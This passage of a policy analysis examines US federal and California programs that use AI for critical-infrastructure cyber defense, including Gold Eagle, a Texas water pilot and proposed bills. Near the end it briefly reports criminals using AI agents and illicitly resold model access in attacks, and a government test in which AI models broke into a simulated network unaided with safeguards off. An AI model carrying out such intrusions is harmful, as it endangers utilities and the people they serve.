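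Trump also gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. A company that makes pump controllers could use early access to find flaws in its products, but a utility with 800 connections would probably not be chosen, and it would have nobody to run the model.

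The clearest early result was CISA's June directive on which flaws federal agencies must fix first. But CISA had to carry out the executive order with a much smaller staff than in 2024. *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, reported that the agency planned to use more AI on its own networks and issue binding directives telling other agencies to do the same. Lisa Perdelwitz, an IANS expert, doubted that CISA still had the capacity to build programs that worked in practice and were not "simply administratively complete".

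### Gold Eagle

The same order told the Treasury Department to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The deadline passed on July 2. In the following days, a commentary in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse might collect information and then stall on repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

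Gold Eagle is meant to deal with the large number of flaws that AI models are finding. Suppose three AI companies find the same flaw in a pump controller. Normally, each might report it to the manufacturer, whose engineers would have to work out that the reports describe the same flaw. If the companies report to Gold Eagle instead, its software should spot the duplicates and help check that the flaw is real. A report that qualifies becomes a case in VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that analysts use to coordinate with manufacturers. The government is then supposed to help distribute the patch and tell operators how urgent it is.

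Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on security flaws and does not order companies to fix them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A small utility benefits if that coordination brings a patch sooner or with a clearer warning.

In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) called this coordination "unprecedented" and wrote that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. It did not say how many had been reported or repaired. It said the program relied on the government's existing authorities and resources.

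CISA's August 14 description was more modest. The agency called Gold Eagle a software capability for receiving reports, removing duplicates and supporting checks. Jamison (2026) explained in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that it would supplement the work of private organizations, not replace it. This would be useful, but it is only the first part of the job Trump assigned to the clearinghouse.

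Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts were divided about the clearinghouse's prospects. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought it could be valuable by checking reports before they reached programmers. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was somewhat outdated because organizations had become better at using the models. The curl project's experience with false reports supports Moussouris's view.

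Lorenc saw more value in warnings that also tell people what to do. The government knows things about foreign hackers' targets that manufacturers do not, so it can help decide which flaws are urgent. It can also suggest other ways to protect industrial equipment that cannot be patched, which may be the most useful service for water systems. The security company Mandiant reported in March that patches came an average of seven days after attackers could exploit a flaw, so advice to disconnect a controller could help before a patch exists.

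The main practical doubt is about staffing. Moussouris said the Carnegie Mellon team that handles the cases could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, because they could find in one place what they would otherwise have to steal from many companies.

She and other experts also questioned putting the Treasury in charge of the work. Large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview, which partly explains the choice. But researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team for years and have no comparable relationships with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and return to the system Congress had already set up.

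Companies may also hesitate to report flaws if they are unsure whether the law protects them. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers what they send to Gold Eagle. The administration's new program therefore depends partly on a law that Congress keeps extending for short periods.

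### The Texas water pilot

The federal program most similar to Newsom's offer to utilities is Project Watershed 250, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross announced in San Antonio on August 31. It gives Texas water utilities free AI tools, simulated attacks and advice from private companies for six months, according to *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cairncross's office oversees it with Texas Cyber Command, the state's cybersecurity agency. Its purpose is to "find out what works", as quoted in *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* (Starks, 2026).

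The companies volunteer their services, and critics complained that the pilot had no significant budget. Using volunteers lets the government start quickly, without waiting for Congress, and a six-month trial is a sensible way to test tools before buying them for thousands of utilities. But a utility may come to depend on a tool that the company later withdraws or charges for. The administration had also proposed cutting CISA's penetration tests, so utilities elsewhere could lose free testing while those in Texas gain it.

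Texas is the first state in the pilot. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the results will inform a possible expansion to other states. The six-month pilot ends around the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge, and it currently does not help water utilities in California.

Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) describes states and the federal government as each having capabilities the other lacks. Newsom's office made a similar point when it objected to federal cuts, but the White House chose to work with Texas, whose Republican governor, Greg Abbott, helped launch the pilot.

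### The federal task force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds consumers and religious organizations to the list.

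Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, published the day after the announcement, that CISA was missing from it. Four weeks later, the agency was still absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

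CISA's absence from the task force matters because its regional staff already work with utilities, though it may be contributing in private and still helps run Gold Eagle. Clayton oversees agencies that collect intelligence on foreign hackers, and the Federal Trade Commission protects consumers and competition, but neither normally helps a town secure its pumps. Trump described the task force's role as coordination and outreach, so it probably won't provide tools or grants directly to utilities.

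### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Two days after Newsom's announcement, Representative Josh Gottheimer presented the AI Cyber Defense Act, a federal bill with a very similar name and aim. He introduced it in the House on September 21. Two Republicans, Don Bacon of Nebraska and Zach Nunn of Iowa, and two Democrats, Hillary Scholten of Michigan and Greg Landsman of Ohio, joined him as sponsors.

The bill would create a pilot program at CISA. The Department of Homeland Security would buy AI tools, and infrastructure operators could apply to use them free, with technical help. Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would get priority, Starks reported. The example utility would therefore get priority under the bill, whereas Newsom's directive gives no order of priority.

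The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget laws. The full amount would give the pilot about $20 million a year, or roughly $400 a year for each community water system in the country if none went to hospitals, power companies or other infrastructure. The pilot could therefore help some operators a great deal, but not most of them.

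Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues that small communities cannot afford to have AI models analyze their systems. In his office's *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (2026), he also said that CISA had found critical vulnerabilities in more than one in ten water systems, and that over 80 percent of these involved software flaws discovered before 2017. An ordinary scanner can find flaws that old, which weakens the case for buying the most powerful models. Getting someone to repair the flaws is harder, so the technical help in the bill may be worth more to a small utility than the AI.

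He announced a second bill, the Securing Our Critical Infrastructure Act, that deals more directly with the shortage of people. It would set up a service at CISA to warn small and medium water and electric utilities of threats and help them respond quickly. Each utility would have one point of contact, so an operator who notices a pump running abnormally at 3 a.m. would know whom to call.

Both bills depend on CISA having enough staff. Gottheimer criticized the administration for weakening the agency but understated its budget cut. He cited the $134 million cut that a House panel approved in 2025, but the final law cut twice as much.

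Unless both chambers pass the AI Cyber Defense Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Gottheimer or another member will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers by then, which should improve its chances, but Trump could still veto it.

### States, cities and private companies

New York took a more traditional approach, raising its grants for water cybersecurity from $2.5 million to $9 million without promising AI. That is close to the $9.6 million in federal grants that Cal OES offered California's local bodies in early 2026, but New York's money is only for water systems. Newsom's directive promised advanced capabilities but did not include a budget. A utility that already knows its pump controller is unsafe but cannot afford a new one would benefit more from a grant than from those capabilities.

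New York's Department of Financial Services also responded to frontier models by advising the companies it regulates, such as banks and insurers, to consider whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. Wiley Rein noted that the department had not proposed running a program to do this for them.

During the July attacks, hackers took away operators' control of equipment at two municipal water systems in New Jersey, in Cape May and Woodbine. Gottheimer said staff turned valves and ran pumps by hand, then quickly secured the systems with help from the state's cyber team and federal agencies. His account, which does not credit AI, suggests that a state can help a small utility a good deal by providing skilled people.

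The National League of Cities, which represents city governments, has its own initiative, and the Center for Internet Security has a pilot with OpenAI. The center is a promising partner because it runs MS-ISAC and works with thousands of public bodies, most of which would not approach an AI company themselves. If the pilot becomes a regular service for members, California's public utilities could benefit, since the state already pays for their basic membership.

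Most other industry programs concentrate on software makers. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell all coordinate work on vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Lorenc hopes these projects will cooperate with Gold Eagle, but anyone who finds a flaw will need to know which program to report it to first. A water district will notice these projects mostly through faster patches from its suppliers.

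The claim that California's program is the first in the nation is therefore true only in a narrow sense. California may be the first state to announce a program that promises AI-based defenses to state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators together. The Texas pilot came three weeks later and covers only water, and Wiley Rein's September survey describes no other state program like California's, though the firm gave only a few examples. But in June, before Newsom acted, Trump had directed the federal government to help utilities use AI for defense.

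### How the programs compare

The programs with the most similar aims divide the work and costs differently. The table describes each program as its sponsors first presented it, except that the Gold Eagle entry also draws on CISA's August description.

| Program | Who gets help | Who pays | Who runs the AI | How to judge results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Program | State agencies, local governments, infrastructure partners | No new money announced | Probably Cal-CSIC | No measure announced |
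| Gold Eagle | Software makers, federal agencies, infrastructure operators | Existing federal budgets | Federal agencies and Carnegie Mellon | No public baseline by mid-August |
| Project Watershed 250 | Texas water utilities | Mostly companies that volunteer | Private companies supply the tools | Six-month trial before a possible expansion |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Infrastructure operators that apply, with priority for small, rural and public ones | Up to $100 million in federal money, if Congress provides it | Operators, with federal help | Pilot that ends in 2031 |

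California's program covers the widest range of public bodies, which could be a strength. If Cal-CSIC finds a new kind of attack on a state prison's pumps, it can warn every water district the same day. But Cal-CSIC is small and may have to divide its time among state departments, cities and utilities, while the Texas pilot can concentrate on water.

A utility with 2,500 customers can use the help only if someone else pays for the tool and the hours of work that follow. Gottheimer's bill comes closest to covering both, but it is not law. The companies in Texas may cover both for a while, and may also gain customers by doing so.

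The programs are weakest on measuring results. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline for Gold Eagle, warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The same advice applies to California. Before a program starts, a state could count the utilities with controllers exposed to the internet, then repeat the count a year later. It should also compare participating utilities with similar ones outside the program, because many utilities will have disconnected their controllers after the July attacks anyway.

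### A redirection or a retreat?

The administration argues that it is moving cyber defense toward faster tools and closer work with industry. Cairncross said in September that the government was working with companies to deploy AI models across infrastructure sectors, and that he believed this was "functioning well". Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, also reported that Cairncross thought Claude Mythos Preview had given the work a clear focus. Cairncross acknowledged the problem of old, unsupported systems and wanted incentives to replace them.

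Helping a manufacturer fix a flaw in its controller may do more good than sending an adviser to each town, because one flaw can affect hundreds of utilities. Private companies also build the best AI models, and the government needs their cooperation to use those models well. But Cairncross did not say how many utilities the effort has reached or how many flaws it has repaired, so his claim that it is working is hard to check.

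Critics reply that the administration has weakened the agency best placed to do this work. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had not received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, though other agencies had, and had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. One industry source said companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it once would have.

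The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that often criticizes Trump, described CISA as "in tatters", pointing out that it had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since he took office and had lost nearly all its senior career officials. The center was particularly concerned because the June order made CISA one of three agencies responsible for testing the hacking abilities of new AI models.

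Some of this criticism needs qualifying. Axios relied partly on anonymous sources and published its report a week before Trump signed the order that gave CISA several new tasks. CISA's acting director had told staff he planned to hire more than 300 people. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that the agency was effective at protecting infrastructure, so restoring it to its former size might not solve the problem.

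The federal government still helps with cybersecurity, but it has moved toward coordinating the response to flaws in widely used software and toward tools that private companies provide, while proposing to cut the tests and advisers that small utilities can use directly. These kinds of help are poor substitutes for each other. Gold Eagle may get a patch to a controller's manufacturer sooner, but it cannot send someone to a town of 2,500 people to find a modem that a contractor left connected.

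## The program since the announcement

By December 6, 2026, almost four months after Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program, the state had published almost nothing about its progress. Web and news searches up to that date found no named AI cybersecurity officer, no purchase of tools for the program, and no city, county or utility that had joined. They also found no draft of the plan that, according to Gizmodo, agencies had to send Newsom by December 8. The copies of Cal-CSIC's web pages that the searches found were older than the announcement, so the center may have posted something that the searches missed.

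Some of this silence is reasonable, since Cal-CSIC has good reason not to tell attackers which tools it uses, and an agency can name its officer in an internal memo. But the center cannot help a water district that does not know how to ask. Hernandez told California's special districts about the program on August 18 but gave them no way to sign up, and no later invitation seems to be public. This suggests that the offer to local governments, the part of the program that matters most to small utilities, had not opened by early December.

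### Related work in the state government

Two days after the announcement, the Governor of California's *California’s latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) reported that CDT and Cal OES were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to scan the state's own code for flaws, rank them and patch them. This is the closest thing to a visible result from the program. Under an agreement with Anthropic, state agencies and departments get Claude at half price, with free training and technical help.

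This is the kind of work Newsom had asked for, but his office listed it among the results of a 2025 order on government efficiency and did not connect it to the program. It probably grew out of CDT's earlier plans, since two days is too short to set up a partnership between agencies. It is still a sensible place to start, because the state can repair its own code without anyone's permission. A water district would benefit only if it used software the state had written.

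Cal OES also has an adviser whose job includes AI and cyber defense. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state government, placed one AI specialist at Cal OES and another at CDT in June, two months before the announcement. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) names the Cal OES adviser as Michael Chen. He used to work at METR, the research group that OpenAI and Anthropic asked to review their models' break-ins. Chen also advises on serious incidents at AI companies and on the risks of models that developers use internally. He could help Cal-CSIC choose tools and test them properly, but he is only one adviser, and his job covers many other subjects.

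The Center for Internet Security is working with OpenAI on an "AI Cyber Defense Pilot" for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The pilot is unrelated to California's program, despite the similar name. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities, decide which to deal with first and improve their everyday security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot is meant to test whether AI helps them make better decisions and respond faster. Its results could be useful to Cal-CSIC, which has announced no trial of its own.

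Two documents due from Cal-CSIC by January 1, 2027 will probably contain little about the program either. One is a report to lawmakers on the center's spending and activities, due by December 31, but it covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, more than a year before the announcement. It is also the last report scheduled in the law, so the center will not have to give lawmakers a written account of the program's first year unless they ask for one.

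The other document, the AI playbook required by AB 979, does not have to offer anyone tools. If Gizmodo is right about the plan for the new program, Cal-CSIC's small staff had to finish it in the same few weeks as the playbook and the report to lawmakers.

### Newsom's later AI measures

Newsom did more in public that autumn to regulate AI developers than to defend networks. In September he signed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them. A week later, Executive Order N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the rules for organizations applying for certification, and until December 1, 2027 to complete its first duties under the auditor law. Newsom also used the order to request recommendations by November 16 on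 stronger safety laws, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that this revived part of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The recommendations, released on November 18, would let the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

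These measures might prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but none of them would secure a pump controller. The recommendation that would help Cal-CSIC most is to require developers to report more kinds of safety incidents. That could close the gap in SB 53, but the Legislature would have to change the law first.

The governor's office published these recommendations two days after the date in the September order. Nobody outside the government can check progress on the August directive in this way.

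### Senator Hurtado's request for the Central Valley

The California Governor's Office announced the program without funding. Eighteen days later, State Senator Melissa Hurtado, a Democrat whose district covers parts of Fresno, Kern, Kings and Tulare counties, asked for dedicated state funding for those counties' emergency services offices. Her office's *Hurtado Urges California and Central Valley Counties to Prioritize Cyber Defense* (2026) does not specify an amount or mention the AI Cyber Defense Program.

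The counties could use the money for security assessments, monitoring, specialist staff, training, secure communications and recovery after attacks, as well as AI tools. Hurtado also wanted the four counties to plan together, because an attack can cross county lines. County offices are a promising place for this work because they already deal with local utilities during floods and fires. One specialist shared by the four counties could also visit small water systems and check for problems such as a modem that a contractor left connected. Cal-CSIC would find it harder to do that for the whole state from Sacramento.

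Hurtado based her appeal on an open letter, *A Call for Collective Action on Cyber Defense*, signed by more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco, Mastercard and Visa. The companies expected AI-enabled attacks to become more widespread and sophisticated within months and said there was a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They asked governments to coordinate their defenses and to fund essential services that lack staff or money. They also wanted hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get defensive AI, authorized security testing and hands-on technical support.

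Many of the signatories sell AI or security products and would gain if governments followed their advice, but banks and payment companies, which buy far more cyber defense than they sell, also signed. Besides software, the signatories asked for security testing and hands-on support, which small utilities lack and which CISA would cut back under Trump's 2027 budget request.

Hurtado's request was poorly timed. The state's fiscal year had begun on July 1, and the Legislature's session ended on August 31, three days after she made it. There is no public sign that lawmakers provided the money. As chair of the Senate budget subcommittee on state administration and general government, she had more influence over spending than most senators, but her best chance was still the next budget. Legislators from California's other 54 counties could reasonably ask for the same in that budget.

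### How the state could pay for the program

Until July 2027, the program will probably have to rely mostly on money that Cal OES and CDT already have. Cal OES can reassign staff, and CDT can share tools it has already bought. The half-price agreement with Anthropic makes that easier, at least for work on the state's own systems.

The playbook's expected costs help show which tasks an agency can absorb within its existing budget. The Government Operations Agency, which only has to be consulted, expected its costs to be minor and absorbable, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Cal OES, which has to write the playbook, expected to need more money and staff. Cal-CSIC will also need more people if it is to run tools for hundreds of utilities.

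Visiting all of California's small community water systems would take roughly 30 specialists a year. The State Water Board estimated in 2020 that about 2,150 of the state's community water systems serve fewer than 1,000 connections. If a specialist spent three days at each, finding controllers that are open to the internet, helping the staff disconnect them, and making sure that the pumps still work, the visits would take about 6,500 working days. In mid-2024, Cal OES had 24 people at Cal-CSIC for all of the center's work. If each specialist cost the state $200,000 a year, the visits would cost about $6 million.

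The three days and the $200,000 are assumptions, and the real figures could easily be half or twice as high. AI could also make some visits unnecessary by identifying the utilities with exposed equipment. The rough total of $6 million is about a quarter of what the 2023–24 budget gave Cal OES for its share of the center, far too much to find by reassigning staff. It is a small sum for the state as a whole, and less than the $11.5 million in federal grants that Cal OES offered in early 2026.

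New money would normally come through the annual budget. A department requests it in a budget change proposal, as Cal OES did for Cal-CSIC in 2022, and the governor decides whether to include the request. The state constitution requires the governor to propose a budget by January 10 and the Legislature to pass one by June 15. Money in that budget becomes available on July 1, almost 11 months after Newsom announced the program. Lawmakers can provide money sooner in a separate bill, but they would need to know what they were paying for, and the program so far has no public plan or cost estimate.

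### What the next governor can do

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won the November election and takes office on January 4, 2027. He will have six days to propose a budget that Newsom's administration has largely prepared. His first real chance to set his own priorities will come in May, when governors revise their January proposals. The state also faces budget challenges (CBS News, *Becerra prepares to take office as California governor, with budget challenges looming*, 2026), which make it a bad year to ask for something new. When the state last expected large deficits, it froze some security spending, and Cal OES paused recruitment for Cal-CSIC.

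Becerra does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI Cyber Defense Program. During the campaign, he and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, agreed that AI safety was important, but neither would commit to the guidelines Newsom set out in September, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Those guidelines concern AI developers, and helping utilities is less controversial than regulating AI companies, so his caution about the guidelines is little indication of whether he would pay to protect water systems.

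The governor can keep the program by telling Cal OES and the other agencies to carry on. A formal executive order that names a leader, sets deadlines and defines who qualifies for help would be firmer. The Emergency Services Act, which governs Cal OES, lets a governor make, amend and rescind orders to carry out the act, according to a 2017–18 California bill. He could also ask lawmakers to write the program into law, as they did with Cal-CSIC.

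Changing the program would be just as easy. Becerra could limit it to water systems and hospitals, for example, or drop the officers and spend the effort on field visits. Newsom left so much open that many changes would not contradict anything he ordered.

Dropping the program would take even less, because Becerra could just stop asking about it. If an agency's AI cybersecurity officer left, the agency could leave the title vacant, and few people outside would notice. But Becerra could not drop Cal-CSIC, its duty to assess risks to infrastructure or the AI playbook, because they are in state law and only the Legislature can abolish them. If the program shrinks under him, the wider access for local governments will probably go first, because it has no such protection and most needs new money.

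### Attacks and tests in the autumn

Newsom justified the program in August by calling attacks "faster, more sophisticated, and more frequent". The evidence about AI then came mainly from tests, and nobody had shown that the attackers of the water utilities had used AI. By December there was much better evidence that criminals were using AI in real attacks.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted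 hacks* (2026).

The British agency's findings support Newsom's claims that attacks had become faster and more frequent, but the agency did not find that they had become more sophisticated, as he also claimed. Its advice fits the July attacks on water utilities, which relied on simple methods. The findings are about Britain, but they may apply to California too, because attackers who use automated tools have little reason to target only one country.

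The best models could do more than those attackers did. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected, but it had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

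The failed attack on a patched network described in California's July guide should therefore no longer reassure agencies much. Patching and hardening still stop most criminal attacks today, because criminals mostly use cheap models and simple methods. If cheap models become as capable as those the institute tested, hardened networks will also need people or tools that can detect intruders quickly. That is the best argument for the AI-based detection and response Newsom asked for, and it is stronger now than in August.

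On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Newsom had no such evidence in August. A targeted utility has not necessarily been breached, and one that has taken its controllers off the internet is much harder to reach, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

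The AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure that Newsom expected came within about two months of his announcement. By then, there was no public sign that the state's AI-based help for local governments was available. A small utility could ask Cal-CSIC for an outside scan and join MS-ISAC at the state's expense, as it could before August 10.
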